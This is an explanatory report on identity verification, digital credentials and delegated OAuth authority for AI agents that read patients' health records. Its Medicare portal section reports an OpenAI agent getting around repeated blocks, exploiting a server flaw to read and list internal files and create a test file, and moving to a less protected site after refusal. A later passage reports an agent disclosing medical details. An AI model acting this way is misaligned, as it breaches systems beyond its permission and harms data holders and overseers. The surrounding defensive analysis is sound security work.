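For a million applicants, that is 109,000 people, though many would succeed with a better photo. Error rates may also differ between demographic groups. NIST requires that any group's rate be at most 25% higher than the whole population's, so if the face comparison rejects 0.6% of people overall, it can reject up to 0.75% of a particular group and still meet the requirement.

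Some people can't begin identity verification because they have no documents or no suitable phone. NIST recommends that identity services let other people vouch for an applicant and provide trusted referees, who are staff trained to identify people in unusual circumstances. It lists homeless people, disaster victims, children and victims of identity theft among those who may need a referee. Someone who can't use face matching can also receive a code by post. NIST thinks this discourages large-scale fraud but acknowledges that a family member could intercept the letter.

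Dana can exploit each exception, since she too can claim to have lost her papers, and she can deceive or bribe a referee. But a hospital that allows no exceptions would keep some patients from their own records. It seems better to offer a slower route in which a person decides, and to have a second staff member review the riskiest cases.

Proofing reduces privacy even when it works. If someone steals Chris's biometric data, he can't change his face as he could a password. NIST requires identity services to get explicit consent before collecting biometric data, and to publish how long they keep it and how they delete it. It recommends, but does not require, deleting the data when a person asks. If Chris proves his identity separately to a hospital, a bank and an employer, all three may hold a copy of his licence.

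### Presenting a digital credential

A digital identity wallet reduces this copying. Chris proves his identity once to an issuer, such as a government, which puts a signed credential on his phone. The credential lists facts about him and is tied to a private key in the wallet. OpenID Foundation's *OpenID for Verifiable Presentations* (2025) defines a way to show it to other services. At an online pharmacy that needs to know whether Chris is over 18, it works like this:

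1. The pharmacy generates a new random nonce and stores it with his session.
2. It sends the wallet the nonce, its own identifier and a list of the facts it wants.
3. The wallet asks Chris whether he agrees to share them.
4. If he does, the wallet sends the facts with the issuer's signature and its own proof.
5. The pharmacy checks both, and confirms that the proof contains its own identifier and the nonce from this session.

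In simplified form, the wallet computes:

proof = Sign(wallet's private key; pharmacy's identifier, nonce, H(disclosed facts))

If a dishonest employee copies the whole answer and sends it to Chris's bank, the bank will find the pharmacy's identifier in the proof and reject it. If the employee sends it to the pharmacy again the next day, the pharmacy will reject it because the nonce won't match the new session. However, the employee can still read the facts in the copy.

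Signing the identifier also stops Dana from relaying a nonce, as signing the service's address does in Ganesan's design for agents' keys. Without the signed identifier, a shop she runs could pass Chris a nonce from his bank and use his answer to log in to the bank as him, as an earlier draft from the OpenID Foundation (2024) explains.

Another attack works even when both the identifier and the nonce are correct. Services often show a QR code on a computer for the customer to scan with a phone. Dana can open the hospital's website on her own computer and send Chris its QR code in a message about a missed delivery. If he scans it and approves the request, the hospital logs Dana's browser in as Chris. The OpenID Foundation describes a fix in which the wallet returns the user to the browser with a secret code, but this doesn't work across two devices. A newer method, in which the browser and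 the phone's operating system handle the request, avoids many of these problems. Chris could also notice that his wallet shows a hospital's name when he expected a delivery company's.

The wallet can also tie its answer to a single purchase. *Types of binding*, a guide for developers working with the German wallet, gives the example of a customer who shares their age to complete a 50-euro payment. The wallet signs a hash of the payment details together with the proof, much as ASU does with a passkey.

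### Sharing one fact without the rest

The pharmacy only needs to know that Chris is over 18, but his credential may also contain his name, address and exact date of birth. With selective disclosure, the wallet reveals only the facts the service needs. In the most common method, the issuer computes a hash for each fact and signs the list of hashes:

*h* = H(salt, name of fact, value)

The salt is a random value, different for each fact. Chris's wallet sends the signed list and reveals only the salt and value for "over 18". The pharmacy hashes them and checks that the result is on the list.

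Without the salt, the pharmacy could work out what the other hashes hide. There are only about 40,000 possible birth dates for a living person, so a computer could hash them all and find the match almost instantly.

Selective disclosure doesn't make Chris anonymous. His credential has the same issuer's signature and public key each time he shows it, so two shops that compare records can tell they have the same customer. The issuer can give him a batch of credentials with different signatures and keys, and his wallet can use each one once. The shops then have no signature or key in common to match, but an issuer that kept a list of the signatures could still identify him if a shop shared its records.

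A credential request can also reveal personal information before the user agrees to share any. If a service requests a credential only from people with a particular nationality, and Chris's wallet immediately returns an error because it has no match, the service learns that he has no such credential. The OpenID Foundation therefore advises wallets to involve the user before answering and to make a refusal look the same as a failed match.

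### The European digital identity wallet

The European Union is building a wallet of this kind for its whole population, though people will not have to use it. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's state information authority (RIA), explains that every member state must offer at least one wallet by the end of 2026. Public services that require electronic identification must then accept it, and from the end of 2027 the duty may extend to private companies in areas such as banking and healthcare.

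Most countries will miss the deadline of 24 December. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three had delivered a wallet. In December, the Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The two statements may differ because a country could have a finished app that lacks certification. RIA reported that three countries had applied for official approval by May, but the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements in December. Germany plans to introduce its state wallet, d-you, gradually from 2027, according to the digital ministry's (BMDS) *Frequently asked questions*.

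The software also needed work at the last large test. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that 74% of 570 tests between participants' systems succeeded at an event in late 2025, but only 44% of 101 tests against the project's shared reference software succeeded.

Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups say the safeguards are not ready and the wallet could make people easier to track. The concern about tracking is technically sound, because the OpenID protocol permits single-use credentials but doesn't require wallets to use them. The risk therefore depends largely on how each country builds its wallet.

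A wallet may also lead more services to ask for identification, because asking becomes easy. Selective disclosure gives no protection if a shop demands Chris's full name and he has to agree or leave. One safeguard is a public register of the organisations that are allowed to request data from wallets. Estonia expects the first version of its register at the end of 2026 or the beginning of 2027.

### Personhood credentials

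An online forum may not need to know who Chris is, as long as no one person is running a thousand accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. By definition, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder uses a separate pseudonym at each service. Services can't link these pseudonyms to each other or to a name, even if they share their records with the issuer.

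One way to build this is to keep a secret *s* in Chris's wallet and compute:

pseudonym = H(*s*, name of service)

The wallet also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer has signed a credential containing *s*, without revealing *s* or the signature. The forum gets the same pseudonym whenever Chris returns, so it can limit him to one account and ban him if he misbehaves. A shop gets a different pseudonym and can't link it to the one he uses on the forum.

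The credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that the same person is using it. If Dana rents credentials from 100 students, she can run 100 accounts on the forum that appear to belong to separate people. The system still makes her attack more expensive, because without it she could create a million accounts for almost nothing. Tying each credential to a phone and a fingerprint would make the attack harder, but a student could agree to unlock the phone whenever she asked.

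Privacy makes this trade harder to detect, since the issuer can't see where anyone uses a credential. Selling a personhood credential is also probably less risky than lending an ordinary digital identity. Someone who borrows Chris's personhood credential can mostly just use up his place on the forum, but with his named credential they might open his medical records or take out a loan in his name.

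Issuers would have considerable power. If most websites required a credential from one government, that government could shut a critic out of much of the internet by refusing to issue one. It could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and the unlinkable pseudonyms would make them hard to spot. Adler and colleagues allow for many issuers, including ones outside government, which would reduce this danger. But if the forum accepts three issuers that don't compare their records, one person can get three credentials and open three accounts. That is probably acceptable for a forum, but it would not be for a vote.

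Having several issuers could also help people without documents. One issuer might check passports, while another might rely on community members who know the applicant. The second would reach more people but would be easier for a dishonest group to exploit.

### When an agent uses a person's login

Suppose Chris has proved his identity in person and logs in to the hospital's website with a hardware key at level 3. The website gives his browser a session secret, which the browser sends with every later request. Chris then tells an agent in the same browser to find a blood test result. The agent's requests carry the same secret, so although the hospital knows that Chris logged in at 9:00, it can't tell whether he or the agent is opening his files at 9:10.

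Inactivity timeouts do little to help, because the agent's clicks count as activity. Under the recommended limits, an agent could keep a level 2 session open for up to 24 hours while Chris slept. If the session paused after an idle hour, NIST would let the hospital resume it with only the session secret and a password or biometric check. An agent that could use the browser's saved passwords might resume the session by itself.

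NIST uses a requirement called authentication intent to show that a person is present at the login itself. The person has to respond to each login request, for example by pressing a button on a hardware key, so that malicious software can't use the key unnoticed. NIST points out that a face scan doesn't always show intent, since a phone's camera can capture someone's face while they are doing something else. NIST recommends authentication intent at level 2 and requires it at level 3, but only when someone logs in or renews a login, not each time they open a record afterwards.

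The hospital could ask for a new passkey signature before it opens Chris's psychiatric notes. The signature would show that someone who could unlock his phone responded at that moment. Chris might still tap out of habit after the agent opens the page, so the request should name the exact record, as an ASU card names the exact action.

A personhood credential has the same limitation as a login. Chris can use his to join the forum and then let an agent write every post. The forum can conclude from the credential that a person holds the account, but not that a person wrote the posts.

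A service could try to detect and block agents by how they click and type, but that would also block agents that people have good reasons to use, such as one that reads a website to a blind patient. If the agent instead had its own credential, linked to Chris's, the hospital could tell which of them was making the request.

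## Releasing sensitive records to an agent that acts for a verified person

Suppose Chris asks his agent what Monday's blood sugar test showed. The hospital has the result, has already checked Chris's identity documents and has registered his passkey. Before its record service gives the result to an agent, it has to establish several things:

| What the hospital must establish | Possible evidence | What could happen without it |
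|---|---|---|
| Which patient is behind the request | Identity proofing and a passkey login | Dana gets Chris's result |
| Which agent is asking | A credential of the agent's own | The hospital can't tell the agent from Chris |
| That Chris gave this agent permission | A record of his consent, made where the agent can't alter it | Any known agent can ask for any patient's results |
| Which records the permission covers, and for what purpose | Limits written into the permission | A question about blood sugar opens his psychiatric notes |
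| That the permission is still in force | An expiry time and a check for withdrawal | An agent he stopped using in March reads his records in December |
| That the request is new | A nonce signed with the agent's key | Someone with a copy of the request gets the result too |

A bank can safely answer a repeated payment request with the first receipt because no more money moves, but a hospital has to check who is asking for records every time. If it resent its first answer to anyone with a copy of the request, a thief who had copied it could get the patient's blood test results.

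Purpose is the hardest item to enforce. The hospital can withhold the psychiatric notes, but once it has sent the blood test results, it can't see whether the agent uses them to answer Chris's question or to fill in an insurance form.

### Naming both the patient and the agent

OAuth has a standard way to put two identities in one token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), define how a program can trade the tokens it has for a new one. For Chris's blood test, it could work like this:

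1. Chris logs in to the hospital's authorisation server with his passkey. He agrees that his agent may read the past year's laboratory results until 18:00. The server gives the agent's software a token that represents Chris.
2. The software sends this token back with a second one that identifies the agent. It also names the service it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
3. The server checks both tokens and confirms that Chris's permission covers this agent and this request.
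4. It issues a new token that only the record service should accept.
5. The record service checks the new token and returns the blood test result.

In simplified form, the new token is:

token = Sign(server's private key; person, agent, recipient, permission, expiry time)

The token that represents Chris can also identify the agent that may act for him. If Dana steals Chris's token and tries to exchange it using her own agent's token, the server can refuse.

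The second token is optional in the standard. Without it, the server can issue a token that names only Chris, which the standard calls impersonation. *AI Agent Identity*, from the login software company Zitadel, suggests a sensible test for choosing between the two approaches, which is whether the service and its logs can identify both the person and the agent. An ID for the app is not enough to identify the agent, because thousands of patients' agents may run in the same app.

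*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., January 2025), an early proposal for applying this idea to AI agents, extends OAuth with three linked tokens. One identifies the person, one describes the agent, and a delegation token connects the two and limits what the agent may do. The paper also proposes translating permissions from everyday language into formal access rules. This would help patients who don't know what an OAuth permission is, but the translation can be wrong. "My recent tests" might become a rule that includes a genetic test, so Chris should see the rule before he approves it.

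### When the agent borrows the patient's login

Chris could skip all of this and give his agent his password. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes this kind of sharing as the most pressing security threat to agent systems. The foundation's members report that assistants at private equity firms log in to email and document systems as partners of the firm, and that agents at insurance companies decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases, the logs record the agent's actions as the person's own. These are members' observations, so they don't show how common the practice is.

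At the hospital, a shared password would let the agent see everything Chris can see, and he could not limit the agent to laboratory results. He would have to change his password to shut the agent out. If the agent had its own credential, the hospital could cancel it without affecting his account. A shared login also makes attackers harder to spot. An agent may open hundreds of records in a minute, and a hospital that learns to ignore such bursts will also ignore them when they come from an attacker.

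NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, also says that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. It describes consumers' agents as harder to manage than a company's own, because the organisation receiving the request has little or no control over the agent's identity. It also predicts that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is as easy. That seems right, because if a hospital gives agents no way to connect, they will probably still log in to its website as patients.

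### Passing the task to a second agent

Chris's agent might ask a specialist agent to interpret the result. If it passed on its own token, the specialist could read everything Chris's agent can. It should instead exchange its token for a narrower one. Let *S*<sub>*n*</sub> be the set of things an agent may do after *n* handovers, and *e*<sub>*n*</sub> the time when its permission expires. Each handover should satisfy:

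*S*<sub>*n*+1</sub> ⊆ *S*<sub>*n*</sub> and *e*<sub>*n*+1</sub> ≤ *e*<sub>*n*</sub>

For example, Chris's agent may read a year of laboratory results until 18:00, and the specialist may read Monday's blood sugar value until 10:05. If a malicious document causes the specialist to request an HIV test result, the hospital refuses. Authenticated prompts, the scheme for signing each instruction, narrow an agent's access in the same way.

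The exchange standard can list every agent in the chain, but the list doesn't enforce any narrowing. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the list identifies each agent without recording the limits set at each handover. The authorisation server also writes the list by itself, without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that passed on the task. Their draft adds a structured record of the chain.

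*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes that any service should be able to check that authority never grew along the chain, without contacting the authorisation server. This saves time, but a service that doesn't contact the server can't detect that Chris withdrew his permission a minute ago. Short expiry times limit the problem. If tokens last five minutes, an agent can keep reading his records for at most five minutes after he withdraws permission. Both proposals are first drafts from the summer of 2026, so for now a hospital has to rely on its authorisation server to narrow each token correctly.

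As with tokens for MCP servers, naming the recipient in the token prevents its reuse elsewhere. Suppose Chris's pharmacy trusts the same authorisation server, and the specialist's dishonest operator presents the hospital token to the pharmacy to get Chris's list of medicines. The pharmacy rejects the token because it names the hospital's record service. The operator can still use it at the hospital until 10:05.

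The same rule applies to the hospital's own programs. If the record service has to fetch Monday's value from an outside laboratory, it should exchange the agent's token for one that names the laboratory.

Narrow permissions can combine to give broad access. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of one agent with access to email and another with access to financial systems. Anyone who can impersonate both agents can access both systems. Even without impersonation, an agent that can only read laboratory results and another that can only send email can together email Chris's results to a stranger.

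It is also unclear what permissions an agent should have when it serves several people. The OpenID Foundation describes an agent in a chat channel with twelve members who have different access rights, and notes that current frameworks cannot represent this. If Chris and his sister share an agent in a family chat, the safest rule is to show only what both may see, since both will read the reply. In a larger group, that rule might leave the agent almost nothing to show.

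### Recognising an unfamiliar agent

The hospital has met Chris, but it may know nothing about the company that runs his agent. A signed credential doesn't help if the hospital has no reason to trust whoever signed it. Dana could set up her own issuer and use it to sign credentials for any program she likes.

The OpenID Foundation recommends a shared system for deciding which issuers to trust, and offers its own standard, OpenID Federation, as one way to build it. The hospital would start with a few organisations it trusts, perhaps including a health authority. One of these would sign a statement about an issuer and limit what that issuer may vouch for, and the issuer would vouch for the agent. The hospital would trace the signatures back to an organisation it trusts and refuse the request if any check failed. This would be easier to maintain than a separate agreement with every company that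 makes agents, but it needs organisations willing to vet those companies.

Even a well-vetted identity is little help in predicting how an agent will behave. The OpenID Foundation distinguishes the agent's program, the running copy, the instructions and other context it has received, the holder of the credential, and the person it acts for. Two agents can run the same model with different instructions and behave quite differently, and existing identity systems can't represent that difference. An agent's identity is useful mainly because it lets the hospital limit the agent, shut it off and trace what it did.

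To make requests traceable, the OpenID Foundation wants services to log who issued each token, which agent received it, who was behind the request, what the token permitted and where, when it was valid, any narrowing of its permissions at a handover, and the final decision. It also recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes. Its members have seen tokens in real use that lasted four months.

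NIST is still working out its guidance on agent identity. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked basic questions such as how an organisation might identify agents and what information about them is essential. The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper, edited by South (2025), also treated agent identity and delegated authority as open long-term problems. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and in October it continued its series on agents with Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

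The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Shaping the future of AI security*, notes that NIST's project doesn't aim to manage external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. To a hospital, a patient's agent could easily be such an agent.

### How health assistants check patients

Two of the largest AI companies already offer assistants that read medical records. OpenAI began opening Health in ChatGPT to adults in the United States in July 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records* reports that the connection to medical records comes from b.well, a company whose network covers more than 2.2 million providers. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a user searches for a healthcare provider, signs in to that provider's website and consents to the connection. Much of the evidence that the user is Chris therefore comes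 from his hospital login, so the connection is less secure if the hospital accepts a weak password.

Anthropic's Claude can use a service called HealthEx, which adds an identity check of its own. Anthropic's *Using the HealthEx Connector in Claude* describes the process:

1. Chris gives a phone number and an email address, takes a selfie, and photographs both sides of his US government ID. The identity company CLEAR checks them and does not pass the images to Claude.
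2. He authorises HealthEx to collect his records and Claude to use them, each for up to a year.
3. He logs in to each hospital's website and consents to release his records to HealthEx. At hospitals that use Epic's record software, he can leave out some kinds of data and choose how long the access lasts.
4. HealthEx collects the records, which takes 10 to 30 minutes.
5. When Chris asks a question, Claude requests only the data it needs for the answer.

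HIT Consultant reports that HealthEx's identity check meets NIST's level 2 for identity proofing.

The hospital releases records to HealthEx, and Claude gets them from there. One blood test is selected only after HealthEx has collected everything Chris agreed to share. The hospital's logs would probably show HealthEx's access but not the question Chris asked weeks later. Anthropic describes the consent as limited to a task, yet the authorisation lasts for up to a year and covers any conversation that uses the connector. Individual tokens can still expire quickly, but Chris might not make a new decision about access for months.

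HealthEx has also worked on a way to collect records without a separate login at each hospital. According to Fierce Healthcare, the method relies on the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), a US arrangement for sharing records between health networks, which recognises patients' access to their own records as a purpose for sharing. This would help patients who have forgotten some of their passwords. It would also make a mistaken identity check more harmful, because someone who passed the check with a forged licence could collect Chris's records from many hospitals without his passwords.

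Default settings also matter, because most people leave them alone. At launch, ChatGPT asked for permission before it used connected records to personalise an answer, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. A stricter option allows only reading, so the new default presumably lets ChatGPT read the records without asking. Chris can switch back to "Always ask".

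A verified patient can also release somebody else's data. Flexpa's *Identity verification* documents a service that connects apps to health insurance records. The service's consent screen warns people insured through an employer that a main subscriber who connects will share the information of everyone on the plan. If Chris is the subscriber, and he passes the identity check and consents, the app also receives his wife's data, even though she did not consent.

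### Rules for health records

FHIR is a standard format for health records, and SMART on FHIR is a way of using OAuth to access them. Hospital record software must support SMART on FHIR to be certified by the US government. To read Chris's blood test, an app requests a permission such as "patient/Observation.rs", which lets it read and search one patient's observations, including laboratory results. Newer versions can limit this to laboratory results. The app must also name the record server it will use, so that a fake server can't collect a genuine token. These permissions cover the patient, the app and the kind of record, but they don't identify a particular agent inside the app or limit what it may use the record for.

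The US health privacy law, HIPAA, gives Chris a right to his records and requires the hospital to verify who is asking for them. It binds hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them, but generally not an app that a patient chooses. HIPAA requires a hospital's suppliers to sign a contract, which OpenAI does not offer for Health in ChatGPT. OpenAI has separate products for clinics. b.well's *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* acknowledges commentators' point that HIPAA no longer covers records once they are in ChatGPT Health. Consumer protection law still applies, as do OpenAI's promises, such as not using connected records to train its foundation models or target advertising.

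In the European Union, health data keeps more of its legal protection when it passes from a hospital to an assistant, because the General Data Protection Regulation applies to the company behind the assistant as well as to the hospital. It prohibits the use of health data without explicit consent or another listed ground. A 2025 regulation, the European Health Data Space, will also give people electronic access to their records across the EU. Its rules will apply to patient summaries and prescriptions from 2029 and to laboratory results from 2031, so someone in Chris's position in Europe may have to wait until then for a uniform way to fetch a blood test.

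### The Medicare statistics portal

These checks protect data only if the service that controls access to it performs them. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending.

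Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident in September. He said the agent had gained "unauthorized access" after getting around blocks that had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI replied that its models "took actions we did not intend", but did not say which. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, an article for The Record, Martin (2026) examined archived copies of the site. The site had required no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added both a login page and guest access, and the site's code sent anyone who used the statistics service to the guest entrance. Martin concluded that the agent might have acted exactly as the site's code directed.

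Documents released in November make that explanation look incomplete. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI reported the problem to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. According to the email, the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, with no account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. This description doesn't fit Martin's suggestion that the files written to the server might have been ordinary chart images. The agency's security team confirmed the vulnerability.

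The site probably had two weaknesses: guest access let the agent in without a password, and a flaw in the server then let it access more than the public statistics. The full record of the agent's actions would confirm or refute this, but neither side had released it when Martin's article appeared.

Reports conflict on whether the agent accessed credentials such as passwords or keys. OpenAI said in its email that it had reviewed the incident and found no evidence of access to credentials, personal information or individual patients' records. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* reports that the agent accessed credentials. If iTnews is right, the damage could extend to any other system that accepts those credentials.

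A nonce could not have protected these files, because the server accepted new requests from anyone and nobody needed to replay an old one. Publishing national statistics without a login is reasonable, but letting the public page reach internal files on the same server put those files at risk. Guest access also leaves no name in the logs. The agency's security staff read OpenAI's email twelve weeks after the incident.

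The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. An agent refused at one site may move on to a less protected one. If Chris's hospital carries out every check but a research partner keeps a copy of his results on an open server, the copy is the easier target.

### After the result reaches the agent

Even if every check works, once Chris's agent has the blood test in its context (the text the model reads before it answers), it can save the result in a memory file, put it in a web search or send it to the specialist agent in an ordinary message. None of these steps needs the hospital's token, so the token's narrowed scope, expiry time and named recipient no longer limit where the result goes. In *Agents of Chaos*, Jarvis disclosed medical details from a mailbox it was authorized to read.

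Withdrawing permission stops future requests but does not retrieve copies already released. When a user disconnects a source from Health in ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in the user's conversations stays until the user deletes those conversations. ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from the synced records, but it can create them from conversations about health and use them in later chats. Anthropic says it designed Claude's memory not to use sensitive health data in future conversations. The OpenID Foundation warns that memory shared across sessions can carry personal data into places without suitable controls, and that model providers may log sensitive data without users knowing.

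Patients want some disclosures. OpenAI's examples include choosing a restaurant that can accommodate an allergy and sending a running partner a training plan based on health data. Chris may want the restaurant to know about his nut allergy but not want his running partner to learn about his blood sugar. No access rule at the hospital can distinguish the two disclosures, because both begin with the same legitimate request for his records.

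The companies have therefore added checks when data leave the assistant. Before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could reveal health information, it checks whether the sharing matches the user's request, and it may ask for confirmation. When a conversation involves HealthEx data, Claude asks for consent to each additional connector. OpenAI also has testers try to defeat its safeguards, but its launch announcement doesn't include figures for how often the testers succeed.

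The hospital can reduce the risk by releasing less. It could tell the agent only that Monday's value was above the normal range, much as a digital wallet can show that someone is over 18 without giving a birth date. The agent couldn't leak the number, but it couldn't compare the result with last year's either. A gateway could block all outgoing messages after the agent has read a medical record, but then the agent couldn't book the restaurant. Filtering messages for medical details is less disruptive but also less reliable. A filter might catch the blood sugar value in an email to Dana but miss a sentence asking her to make Chris a dessert without sugar.
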